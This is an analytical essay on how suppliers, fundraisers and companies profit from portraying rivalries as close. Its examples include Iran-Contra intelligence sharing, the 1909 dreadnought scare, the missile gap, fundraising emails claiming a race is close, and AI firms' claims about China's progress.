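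Iraq depended on the Americans most for information about targets deep inside Iran. In November 1986 Iraqi aircraft bombed tankers at Larak Island, about 750 miles south of Iraq. Pilots could report hits, but after a raid on a distant oil terminal, Iraq might need satellite images to tell whether the terminal was still working. Iraq could easily check a forecast of an Iranian attack, but only once the attack had begun, as it discovered at Faw.

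Neither government could easily check the most important fact about its supplier, that it was helping the enemy as well.

### What exposure cost

A Lebanese magazine revealed the American dealings with Iran on 3 November 1986, and Reagan acknowledged the arms shipments on 13 November. According to the History News Network's *Papers From Iraqi Archive Reveal Conspiratorial Mind-Set of Hussein*, Saddam Hussein told his aides on 15 November that this could "only be a conspiracy against Iraq". He thought Washington wanted to prolong the war and increase Iraqi casualties. In December the Washington Post reported that the CIA had been helping Iraq to bomb Iran's oil terminals.

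Iraq kept accepting the intelligence. Even if it distrusted American motives, it had no better source of satellite data. Its ambassador asked to see Casey, who offered no apology for the dealings with Iran but promised to keep the secret channel open. The sharing continued until the war ended, and some of it went on until May 1990, according to State Department papers cited by the Los Angeles Times.

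But the loss of trust hurt the United States. After the arms sales were exposed, it offered Iraq more help but had more trouble getting it to listen. Wright reports that the United States spent more than a year advising Iraq on how to retake Faw, partly because it feared an Iranian breakthrough and partly to restore its credibility with Arab governments. Iraq resisted the advice at first, and foreign advisers said it lost valuable time as a result. At home, the number of Americans who approved of Reagan's performance fell by 30 percent, according to the journalists who edited the congressional report.

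### Hostages, influence and balance

People in Washington had different aims for the two relationships. The CIA began helping Iraq to keep it from collapsing. The official purpose of the sales to Iran was to gain influence there and eventually improve relations. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Tower Commission concluded that the real purpose was to free the hostages. Profits for the Contras became another motive in early 1986.

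The bargaining over the hostages also gave Iran a good deal of leverage. Washington delivered 1,000 TOW missiles in February 1986 and received no hostages in return, only a promise of another meeting. The Iranians then asked for HAWK parts. The CIA's head of operations, Clair George, later explained that the captors would never release everyone at once, because the hostages were their only leverage. Washington was evidently unable to use the closeness of the war to set the terms of the trade.

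When the Americans running the sales wanted more money, they lied about what the weapons cost. North's explanations for the high prices included the cost of restarting production lines and buying parts back from other countries. None of the memos, testimony or press reports about the affair cited above shows him or anyone else trying to raise prices by telling Iran or Iraq that the war was more even than it was.

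Washington's efforts to create a real balance could still have increased its leverage. In the ceiling-price model, if A leads by 1, the swing player's help is worth up to 24.2 points. If the swing player first gives B enough real help to cut the lead to 0.5, its next contribution is worth up to 34.1. Supporting the losing side can therefore make the swing player's further help more valuable without any false report. The American help for Iraq in 1984 fits that pattern, but showing that leverage was the motive would require evidence that Washington then demanded something from Iraq in exchange. The only return the Senate committee mentions is some useful intelligence.

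## Arms estimates from interested parties in 1909 and 1957–61

An arms manufacturer or a branch of the armed forces normally serves only one of two rivals. It can't threaten to join the other side, but it still gains when its customer feels threatened. Suppose a supplier can add 2 units of strength to A and nobody is helping B. In the ceiling-price model, that help is worth 2.3 points to A if A leads by 2, and 47.7 if the rivals are level. It is worth 68.3 if A believes it is 1 unit behind, because the help then turns a probable defeat into a probable victory. The supplier can therefore earn more by claiming that the rival is slightly ahead than that the two are level.

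In Britain in 1909 and the United States after 1957, people who stood to gain from higher military spending were among those warning that a rival was catching up or would soon be ahead. In both cases the rival turned out to be much weaker than predicted.

### Mulliner's warning about Krupp

Britain's two-power standard required the Royal Navy to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two navies combined. By 1909 people were counting dreadnoughts, the large ships named after HMS Dreadnought, which Britain began building in 1905.

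Herbert Hall Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns and mountings. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty, which ran the navy, that the German firm Krupp was greatly enlarging its gun works at Essen. A dreadnought's guns and mountings took longer to make than its hull, so Krupp's capacity limited how many ships Germany could finish.

Mulliner's firm, Coventry, needed orders. According to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a hostile account by campaigners, it had invested in a plant for big guns that was standing idle. Hansard (1909), the official record of parliamentary debates, supports this. In April, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, explained that the Admiralty had so far bought its 12-inch gun mountings from only two firms, neither of them Coventry. In July, an MP complained that much of Coventry's plant was idle for lack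 of orders.

The Admiralty saw the conflict of interest at once. Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, noted on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source" was desirable. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty already had such confirmation. A senior officer later wrote that the Admiralty had known of the extensions at Essen in 1905. Commander Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, visited Essen in 1906 and 1907 and reported two new workshops of 22,000 square metres each. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the Director of Naval Intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, remarked that the letter only confirmed earlier reports. Mulliner's information about Krupp was therefore broadly true.

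### Ships ordered ahead of schedule

The Admiralty worried more about Germany's building plans than its building capacity. German law fixed a timetable for new warships. In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships not due for contract until April 1909. The new British attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the report and added that shipyards were collecting materials.

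The Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at Vickers and former naval officer, for independent corroboration. In late February 1909 Dawson visited Hamburg and reported that the Blohm und Voss yard had laid down no extra warships, though it was gathering material for one. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel, about a month before the contract was due.

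Dawson worked for Vickers, one of the two firms that sold the navy its heavy gun mountings, so his employer also stood to profit from a scare. Seligmann supposes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson and not Mulliner because of Dawson's naval background. But Dawson's report from Hamburg included a finding that weakened the case for new orders, which someone who only wanted to cause alarm might have left out.

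If Germany finished these ships early too, it would have far more dreadnoughts in spring 1912 than Britain had assumed. The table uses Seligmann's figures and compares each number with the 18 that Britain expected to have by then.

| German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 | Number | British lead with 18 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier British assumption | 13 | 5 |
| Forecast after the reports of early orders | 17 | 1 |
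| Highest figure thought possible | 21 | −3 |
| Actually completed | 10 | 8 |

Arming All Sides gives nine completed ships instead of ten. On either count, even the calm forecast of 13 was too high.

### The Commons debate and the eight ships

On 16 March 1909 McKenna told the House of Commons that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he said Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912. A year earlier the Commons had approved only two new ships, expecting them to give Britain 12 to Germany's nine, according to another report there. The Spectator (1909) called the government's calculations "so confused and so tentative" that it would not go into them.

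The government asked for four dreadnoughts and reserved the right to order four more if the fears proved justified. A Conservative MP supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Arming All Sides reports that the Commons approved the second four on 26 July by 290 votes to 98. Britain therefore ordered eight dreadnoughts that year, compared with two the year before.

### How much Mulliner mattered

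Arming All Sides gives Mulliner much of the credit for this. He saw the prime minister at Downing Street on 3 March 1909, and ten days later the government published its increased naval budget. But the sea lords, the admirals who helped run the Admiralty, had signed a statement on 15 January vouching for the German acceleration, and had threatened to resign if the government ignored it. Mulliner may have helped persuade ministers in March, but the Admiralty had already made up its mind.

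The Otago Witness' *Extensions at Krupp's* (1909) summarises Mulliner's August letter to The Times, in which he complained that the Admiralty had ignored his 1906 warning and said that he had then taken steps to inform the government. Sir Vincent Baddeley, a senior Admiralty official, later remembered Heath and Dawson as the most important sources. Coventry replaced Mulliner with a rear admiral and soon began to receive large orders.

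Historians disagree about whether the Admiralty believed its own warning. A. J. A. Morris thought the fears rested on assumption and suspicion, and Nicholas Lambert argues more generally that the Admiralty exploited public alarm about Germany to win money. Seligmann thinks the belief was sincere. Slade recorded it in his diary, and Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the sea lords, set out the forecasts of 17 and 21 ships in a private letter to another officer. As late as January 1913, an internal naval publication still listed the early contracts as fact. Seligmann is more cautious about Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, because Fisher changed his arguments to suit the moment. But he notes that Fisher fought much harder for this programme than for earlier ones.

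### A correct report and a wrong conclusion

At the end of March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, admitted that he had promised the contracts for two ships early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that the navy still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. Hansard (1910) lists the official German completion date for both ships as 8 April 1912, almost exactly three years after the contracts were due, and neither ship entered service early.

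The Admiralty was therefore right to report that work had started early but wrong to infer that the ships would be finished early. Slade thought Germany might complete ships in little more than two years, but its yards took 36 to 40 months. British observers had seen excellent shipyards and gun shops, but not the late design changes, slow inspections, or delays at the firms that supplied nearly all of Germany's armour plate.

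The Admiralty had also heard a harmless explanation. Dumas later said he told the Admiralty in August 1908 that German yards were starting ships early to keep their men employed during a depression. Ten days after meeting Dumas, Fisher wrote in a letter that Germany would lay down an extra ship to take advantage of slack work in the dockyards, which supports Dumas's account. By the following spring, naval leaders preferred a more threatening interpretation of the same activity.

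### Estimates of Soviet missiles

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, soon after its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

The government's secret forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services prepared together. Any of them could record a dissent. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the highest forecast came in December 1957, when the agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The table shows their later estimates for mid-1961, which count launchers instead of missiles.

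| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | State Department | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Towards 200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | Between 150 and 200 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

The February 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and the August 1960 figures come mainly from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June figures are in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures are in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even the September range was somewhat high, according to the CIA's history, and analysts later lowered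 it again.

The Air Force had the most to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force, since it operated America's own bombers and ICBMs. In a popular-history magazine, Gresham connects high Soviet figures from Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, with its commander's wish for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as were eventually built. But in February 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 did not stand out from those of other agencies. The Army and Navy forecast 140 missiles, more than five times the top of the September 1961 range, although they competed with the Air Force for money. The CIA was just as wrong, although it operated no missiles. The Air Force's interest therefore can't explain most of the error for that year.

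The agencies differed more about later years. In August 1960, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the CIA expected about 400 launchers in mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. In June 1961 the Air Force expected around 1,450 by 1966. There was less evidence about these years, so each agency's figure depended more on its assumptions. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was 75–125, but the Air Force dissented and expected about 250. The Army and Navy were usually closest, but a low figure also suited services that did not want the Air Force to get a larger share of the budget.

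### What it meant to find nothing

Until 1961, American intelligence could not positively identify any ICBM launch site outside the Soviet test range. The agencies knew a good deal about the missile because they could monitor test flights, but very little about how many the Soviet Union had deployed. In February 1961 the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, drafted a briefing note saying that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They provided estimates because the threat was so serious and military planners needed figures.

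The Army and Navy thought the failure to find sites meant there were few to find. The missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas, used fuel that could not be stored, and depended on railways, so both services believed the United States would have noticed any large building programme. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief warned that dismissing such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

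His Air Force counterpart concluded the opposite, that Soviet secrecy was working and American coverage was poor. He also reasoned from what he took to be Soviet aims. In February 1960 he worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to be fairly sure of severely damaging American bomber bases, and expected it to build that many by mid-1961. In June 1961 he listed about 20 more areas that might contain launch sites. He conceded that some might be mistakes but was sure that others would turn up to replace them. Ruling out a few suspected sites could not have lowered an estimate made this way.

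### Khrushchev's boasts and Tirpitz's denials

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the high estimates. He spoke of strategic equality with the West and even superiority, and the Soviet government began to use the threat of ICBMs before it had any ready to fire. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, sent to the White House in 1961, explained that Soviet propaganda had relied heavily on achievements in space to support these claims. Satellite launches were evidence that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets, but not of how many missiles it had deployed.

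Khrushchev was bluffing, as Fearon's theory predicts a weaker rival would. His claims also suited the American Air Force, which wanted the Soviet force to look large for different reasons. Because both sources had an interest in the same exaggeration, their apparent agreement was little evidence that the Soviet force was large.

In 1909, by contrast, the German government declared that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912 (Hansard 1909). This was much closer to the truth than the Admiralty's forecasts, but Tirpitz had hidden the early contracts, so British officials gave his assurances little weight. Khrushchev's boasts and Tirpitz's denials both ended up supporting high estimates of their countries' strength.

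### Waiting for the truth and photographing it

Britain could not check its forecast directly because German yards refused to admit the British attaché and the Admiralty distrusted German official dates. A claim about how many ships Germany would complete by the spring of 1912 could therefore go unrefuted until close to that date, after Britain had ordered its eight ships in 1909.

The Americans had a better way to check. Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, operated from August 1960, according to the National Security Archive. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits Corona and the high-flying U-2 aircraft with the breakthrough in intelligence on Soviet missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a spy inside the Soviet Union, may have helped too, since Gresham writes that the September 1961 estimate used some of his material.

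By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. They found five confirmed or possible complexes, including two in places they had not suspected, and nothing at many of the suspected sites. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and to concentrate on a better model.

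The photographs also showed about 50 sites in the western Soviet Union for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The agencies became more certain of their existing estimate of 250–300 medium-range launchers, and thought that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had previously assumed. Evidence that lowers one estimate and supports another is easier to trust than evidence that always favours the same budget.

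The satellites belonged to a government with its own interests, but rival agencies could examine the same pictures. The pictures were therefore a better check than a second supplier with the opposite motive, because Washington would have had to assess that supplier's claims too. The Air Force still did not accept the new total, though it cut its own figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50, which was still twice the top of the majority's range.

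Satellites would have helped Britain less in 1909. Dawson had seen a real keel at Danzig, and a photograph would have shown the same thing. The Admiralty misjudged how quickly Germany would finish the ship, so it would have needed to watch the work for many months. The missile estimates were wrong about how many launchers already existed, which photographs could settle much sooner.

### Telling inflation from caution

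Worst-case reasoning can be honest. If having too few ships would do Britain 20 times as much harm as building four it did not need, it should build the four whenever the risk of a shortage is above 5%. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, made this case in 1909 when he wrote that what mattered was what the Germans could do if they had to, not what they said they had done.

But a 5% risk can justify the ships only if the damage would be that great, and it does not make the threat likely. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence director distinguished between what was likely and what was worth preparing for. He thought the Soviet Union probably had 75–125 launchers, but he also wanted the estimate to include the largest force consistent with the evidence, which he put at 200. He said 200 was much less likely than half that number. A president could then prepare for 200 without thinking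 that number likely. McKenna also told the Commons only that four extra German ships were possible, but probably few of the people who shouted for eight British ships remembered the qualification.

A supplier can sell more easily to a cautious government than to the careful buyer discussed earlier, who bought only when the probability reached 60%. The supplier only needs to persuade the government that a danger is more than 5% likely, and true but alarming facts may be enough. The new workshops at Essen were real, for example, and Mulliner's firm could still benefit from a scare.

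An outsider who sees only the published figure usually can't tell whether its source is lying or being careful. Private papers are a better guide, and the Admiralty's mostly suggest that it believed its own estimates. Still, officers who already distrusted Germany, and whose service would gain from new ships, may have found the threatening interpretation easier to accept. The American estimates were secret, so nobody wrote them simply to frighten the public, but the Air Force could still hope to influence the officials who read them and decided its budget.

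The declassified estimates do not show whether the Air Force's analysts believed their figures. The analysts gave reasons for the figures and lowered their count of existing launchers when the photographs arrived, but deliberate deceivers might also have lowered it once the old count became indefensible. Neither Seligmann's research nor these estimates include anything like Oliver North's 1986 memo about deceptive intelligence for Iran.

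## Campaign fundraising and the claim that an election is close

A political campaign can test whether the way it describes a race affects donations. It asks hundreds of thousands of supporters for money at once, so it can describe the race one way to half of them and another way to the rest, then compare what each half gives. Nobody can run a similar test on the naval scare of 1909 to see how many ships Parliament would have bought after a calmer forecast.

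Before the 2014 US congressional elections, fundraising emails from both parties called the contest close and said that their own side was losing, according to Nyhan (2014) in *New NYT*. The senders included Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats, and the Republican senator Rand Paul.

### Two emails about Florida

On 30 June 2014 the Democratic Governors Association (DGA), which raises money for Democratic candidates for governor, emailed all 660,542 addresses on its fundraising list about Florida, where Charlie Crist was challenging the Republican governor, Rick Scott. Rogers et al. (2017), in *Belief in a Favorable Future*, used the mailing to test whether people do less for a cause when they expect it to win. Each address received one of two emails, chosen at random. One said Democrats were "LEADING" Scott 44 to 40 and asked for help to protect the lead. The other said they were "LOSING"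 41 to 42 and asked for help to turn the race around. Both emails drew on real recent polls.

| | "LEADING", 44–40 | "LOSING", 41–42 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 330,302 | 330,240 |
| Share opened | 12.05% | 12.33% |
| Share clicking on the donation link | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| Number of gifts | 145 | 196 |
| Average gift | $20.38 | $22.52 |
| Total raised | $2,954.50 | $4,413 |

The losing version brought in 35% more gifts and 49% more money. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in the number of gifts (p = 0.006). The evidence for a difference in money is weaker (p = 0.077), and that difference came from previous DGA donors, not new ones. The sums were very small for a list of this size. At the same rates, the losing version would have raised about $8,800 from the whole list and the leading version about $5,900.

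Early reports gave larger effects. The Dish's *Falling Behind Is A Winning Strategy* (2014) quotes a press account saying that emails describing Crist as behind raised roughly 60% more. Rogers and Moore (2014), in *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence*, put the advantage at 55% across two email experiments with more than a million observations. Harvard later removed that working paper at their request and gave no reason, so the smaller figures published in 2017 are safer to rely on.

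### Level or slightly behind

The Florida emails differed in two ways. One said that Crist was behind and the other that he was ahead, but the first also described a closer race, with a gap of one point instead of four. If the final margin differs from the poll by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, a small gift is 35% more likely to decide the election when the candidate is one point behind than when he is four points ahead. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it is only 8% more likely. Donors probably don't make such calculations, but closeness alone could account for part of the effect.

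A pilot study suggests that the emails changed whom people expected to win, as well as making the race look closer. Rogers et al. told one group of Democrats that a poll showed a close race with their candidate winning, and told another that it showed a close race with him losing. In the first group 95% expected him to win, compared with 13% in the second and 59% among those who heard of no poll.

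In the Florida test, describing the candidate as slightly behind raised more than describing the candidate as moderately ahead. The test did not compare one point behind with one point ahead, which would separate the two explanations. It also had no tied version, so it can't show whether exact parity would have raised even more.

In theory, the poll margin at which a donor should value giving most depends on how much help she has in mind. If she thinks only of her own $20, she should value it most in a tie. Substantial help, as with the arms suppliers, is worth most to a side that is slightly behind. If she thinks of everyone's gifts together as worth two points in the polls, she should value them most when her candidate is one point down.

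Bad news that doesn't mention the polls can also raise money. Harvard Gazette describes email tests that data analyst D'Agostino ran for Barack Obama's presidential campaign. He projected that the subject line "I will be outspent" would raise $2.5 million and "Thankful every day" only $545,000. The campaign sent the first to tens of millions of supporters and raised $2.6 million. Part of the Florida effect may likewise come from general alarm. In the more recent *Swag against the odds*, Schneider, Savary and colleagues find that supporters of an underdog are more inclined to buy a T-shirt or hat from the campaign instead of donating cash.

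### Choosing among true polls

The DGA could cite a real poll when it told supporters that Crist was losing. Close races attract many polls, and polling errors make their results vary, so a fundraiser can choose among them. Suppose a candidate is truly 4 points ahead and five pollsters each interview about 600 people. Sampling error on the lead then has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so each poll has a 16% chance of showing the candidate level or behind. The chance that at least one poll does so is 58% with five polls and 82% with ten. The campaign can quote such a poll accurately and leave out the others, much as the third party in Szydlowski's model releases only true evidence.

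Rogers and Moore found signs of such selection in 2012. Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's campaigns were both more likely to send emails saying they were barely losing than barely winning. Each campaign could say it was behind because it was writing to its own supporters. Pessimism on both sides makes it easy for rivals to settle in the bargaining model, but here it leads both groups of donors to give more money to the contest.

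The same paper found that undecided voters, unlike donors, prefer a candidate who is barely ahead. A campaign therefore does best if its donors hear that it is losing while undecided voters hear that it is winning, and a private mailing list makes that easier.

### Whether closeness brings out voters

Experiments on turnout can test the effects of beliefs about closeness without asking anyone for money. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) asked voters before the 2010 elections for state governor how close they expected the result to be, showed them polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead, and asked again. People changed their estimates, but those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between turnout and how close the polls showed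 the race to be. *One in a Million* notes that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls changed people's beliefs.

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion in Switzerland. They used the canton of Geneva's daily counts of postal votes to compare turnout before and after national polls, which come out on known dates before important federal referendums. Turnout rose sharply right after polls that showed a closer contest, but before the release it had followed the same path regardless of what the poll would show. The extra votes helped the side that was behind, and they estimate that the effects are large enough, under plausible assumptions, to reverse the result of an important referendum.

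Gerber and colleagues gave polls to individuals, while Bursztyn and colleagues studied Swiss polls, which reach a whole electorate through the newspapers. Neighbours may then talk about the close vote and campaigners may work harder, so turnout can rise by more than private beliefs would explain. Bursztyn and colleagues did find the largest effects where newspapers covered the polls most. But they also found that introducing polls had a larger effect in municipalities whose politics were unlike the country's, where local opinion was a poor guide to the national result. This supports the view that polls affected turnout by informing voters rather than by exciting them.

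The Americans in the first study also tended to overestimate the chance of a very close election, so a close poll changed their beliefs less. Swiss voters facing an unfamiliar question, with no candidate's party to guide them, may have started with weaker expectations about the result.

In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) find that such messages raise turnout. They warn that experiments comparing "close" and "not close" messages may confuse the effect of changed beliefs with the effect of a changed tone. The Florida emails have this weakness, since "protect our lead" and "turn this around" differ in tone as well as in the facts they convey.

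The underdog's gain in Switzerland is consistent with the Florida result, in which people did more for a side that was narrowly losing. But voting takes a little time, while donating takes money that could have gone elsewhere, so evidence about one is only a rough guide to the other.

### What donors do across many races

Contribution records show that donors favour close races only slightly, though they would favour them strongly if they wanted to put their money where it could change a result. *Small Campaign Donors* (Bouton, Cagé and colleagues, 2022) uses all 340 million individual contributions reported to the US Federal Election Commission from 2005 to 2020. It defines small donors as those who gave no more than $200 to any one committee in a two-year election cycle. In its main analysis, which covers gifts to Democrats from 2012 to 2020, large donors gave 2.9% more to a candidate in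 a close race than to one in a safe race. Small donors gave 1.0% more, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 49% in Florida. One possible reason is that donors cannot tell which races are close when campaigns everywhere say theirs are. Meisels, Clinton and Huber, in *Giving to the Extreme* (2024), avoided that problem by describing invented candidates to 7,000 people who had given money in the 2018 elections. These donors were told how competitive each district was, and they cared about that roughly as much as they cared about the candidate's ideology. They were as likely to support an extreme candidate in a less competitive district as a moderate one in a toss-up. But they did not have to give any money, and their stated motives were a poor guide to their choices, since those who claimed to care most about a candidate's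 chances responded to competitiveness no differently from those who said they cared about positions.

Small donors may also have other reasons for giving. Bouton and colleagues think they give mainly to express support or anger, and find that advertising affects them more than it affects large donors. An extra 1,000 Democratic television advertisements in a county raised small donors' contributions by 6.3% of their average and large donors' by 2.3%. A claim that the race is close may work on small donors by getting their attention, whatever they believe about the odds.

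### South Carolina and Kentucky in 2020

In 2020 the Democrat Jaime Harrison challenged Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator and prominent ally of President Trump, in South Carolina. Bloomberg Government's *Lindsey Graham Faces Unexpectedly Competitive Re-Election Race* reported that Harrison had raised $29 million and Graham $30.9 million by the end of June, and that polls ranged from a tie to a four-point lead for Graham. Harrison raised another $57 million from July to September. His campaign claimed that no Senate candidate had ever raised so much in three months, according to WFAA, a Texas broadcaster. The previous record was $38 million.

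The polls tightened as donations came in. JimHeath.tv's *Harrison Shatters Senate Fundraising Record as Graham Refuses to Take COVID Test* (2020) cites a late-September Quinnipiac University poll that had Harrison and Graham tied at 48%, and an internal Democratic poll that had Harrison ahead 48 to 47. Heavy reports that on 7 October the Cook Political Report, which rates American elections, called the race a toss-up and said that public and private surveys both showed a tie.

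Harrison once thought $10 million might be enough to beat Graham. He raised about $130 million in all, according to Kinnard, who covered the race for the Associated Press. Harrison lost by 54.5% to 44.2%.

An appeal that called the race between Graham and Harrison tied in early October would have agreed with the best-known evidence. *In Victory Speech Lindsey Graham Calls SC Senate Race Worst Return* notes that most polls before election day gave Graham an edge, while some had the candidates level. A fundraiser could have cited only the closer polls, but these would still have been true reports, and the final margin does not show that anyone lied. Graham based his own public appeal in September on money, asking for donations to help him keep up with Harrison, who was in fact outraising him.

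Honest polling errors can have the same effect on donations as a false report. Suppose Graham was really ahead by 10 points throughout, donors believed the race was tied, and the forecast of the final margin had a standard deviation of 5 points in either case. A small gift would then have looked about 7.4 times as likely to decide the election as it really was. Voters may instead have changed their minds late in the campaign, in which case the donors' mistake was smaller.

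The effect of the money is uncertain. *Jaime Harrison Increased Democratic Vote Against Lindsey Graham by Just 5 Percent* compares Harrison with Brad Hutto, the Democrat who ran against Graham in 2014. Hutto spent a little over $520,000 and won 38.9% of the vote. Harrison spent about 200 times as much and won 5.3 points more. Graham's share hardly moved, from 54.4% to 54.5%, so Harrison's gain corresponds to a fall in other candidates' share. But Graham also spent $60 million, and he might have done better without Harrison's advertising.

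A close race was only one reason to give. Meisels and colleagues use Harrison's total to show how hard it is to separate donors' motives, because they may have been responding to his policies, his character, the tight race or his well-known opponent. The opponent seems to have mattered in Kentucky, where the Democrat Amy McGrath challenged Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. Bouton and colleagues cite her as a candidate who attracted small donors from elsewhere because her opponent was a "nemesis" of their party. McConnell won by almost 20 points. Some of McGrath's donors may have thought the race was close, but people who wanted to oppose McConnell had a reason to give whatever the odds.

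A campaign that calls a hopeless race competitive may believe it. *Campaign Perceptions of Electoral Closeness* (2015) reports a survey of staff from nearly 200 campaigns in 2012. The staff overrated their chances more often than they needlessly feared a close contest. Such optimism could explain why a trailing campaign would honestly but mistakenly claim to be nearly level, though it less easily explains why a leading campaign would claim to be losing.

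### Many small payers and one government

A campaign fundraiser is more like Mulliner than Sonnino, because the fundraiser works for one side and cannot threaten to join the other. Fundraising emails can therefore show only whether supporters give more when told their candidate is narrowly behind, not whether a threat to change sides becomes more valuable when the rivals seem evenly matched. The donor and the campaign want the same candidate to win, but their interests differ over how much the donor should give and where, since $25 spent on a lopsided race is not available for a closer one. If a campaign exaggerates how close its race is, it may divert money from another candidate of the same party.

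More importantly, a campaign can ignore almost everyone who is unconvinced, whereas a supplier that deals with a single government has to persuade that government. The losing email in Florida was a clear success even though only about one recipient in 1,700 gave, compared with one in 2,300 for the leading email. A message that persuades the most responsive 0.06% of an audience might well not persuade a particular government. The Florida result therefore supports the idea that a narrow deficit can raise what people pay, but it gives no estimate of how much more a state would offer.

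Donors also have little reason to check whether a race is as close as a campaign claims. The average gift is about $22, and half an hour spent comparing polls may be worth more to a donor than the money it would save. Many donors are even less attentive than this implies. Before the 2020 election, some campaigns added pre-ticked boxes that turned a single donation into a weekly one. Posner et al. (2023), in *Dark Defaults*, estimate that the boxes raised more than $43 million and increased refund requests by almost $3 million, and suggest that many donors never meant to give weekly. A government that is asked for a province or a fleet can afford analysts, as the Admiralty showed when it compared Mulliner's letters with its attaché's reports. But governments also answer to the public, and a claim that a government's own experts doubt may still influence it by frightening voters.

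Donors learn the margin on election day, but not whether their gifts mattered or what the campaign knew when it asked for them. *The Behavioral Consequences of Election Outcomes* (Dumas and Shohfi, 2018) compares people who had given to candidates who barely won with people who had given to candidates who barely lost. Donors to the winners were substantially more likely to give again to a candidate for the same kind of office. Both groups had backed candidates in close races, so a loss reduced later giving, compared with a win, even where a claim of closeness would have been accurate. A Senate candidate's campaign may have no further use for its donors after November. The DGA asks the same list for money in one election after another, so it has more to lose if its supporters stop believing its emails.

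## Companies' claims about how close China is in AI

American AI companies tell their government how the contest with China is going while asking it for laws, money or permission to sell. The government can check these claims more easily than a campaign donor could, because it has its own evaluators and several outside bodies also measure the gap between the two countries.

Most of these companies, like the arms suppliers of 1909, serve one side and gain when that side feels threatened. The chipmaker Nvidia is an exception because it wants to sell to both sides.

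### OpenAI's list of Chinese advantages

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied on 13 March in a letter from its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that America was still ahead but that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Lehane also wrote that R1, the model DeepSeek had released in January, was at best on par with several American models.

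OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on the security of the most advanced models, at a time when state legislatures were considering 781 AI bills. It wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work, and warned that without this right "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked for government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans for data centres, faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies, and paid projects to build models for national security. It wanted strict controls on chip exports to China to continue.

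The letter lists four strategic advantages China has. One is the state's power to marshal data, energy, talent and money, and another is its influence over countries that take its infrastructure loans. The other two are American state laws that burden American companies and copyright rules that Chinese developers can ignore, both of which OpenAI wanted changed for its own benefit.

OpenAI also proposed that the government compare American AI with that of competitors, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI would have had little reason to suggest this if it expected to be caught lying. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, and its results are among the best evidence on whether OpenAI was right.

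### Nvidia and permission to sell

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his best-known claims about China while the company was trying to keep or regain access to the Chinese market.

| Date | Huang's statement | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Export control was "a failure" | Washington had just required a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for China |
| By October 2025 | China is "nanoseconds behind" in chips | Nvidia hoped to resume H20 sales |
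| November 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Nvidia had failed to get permission to sell its more powerful Blackwell chips |

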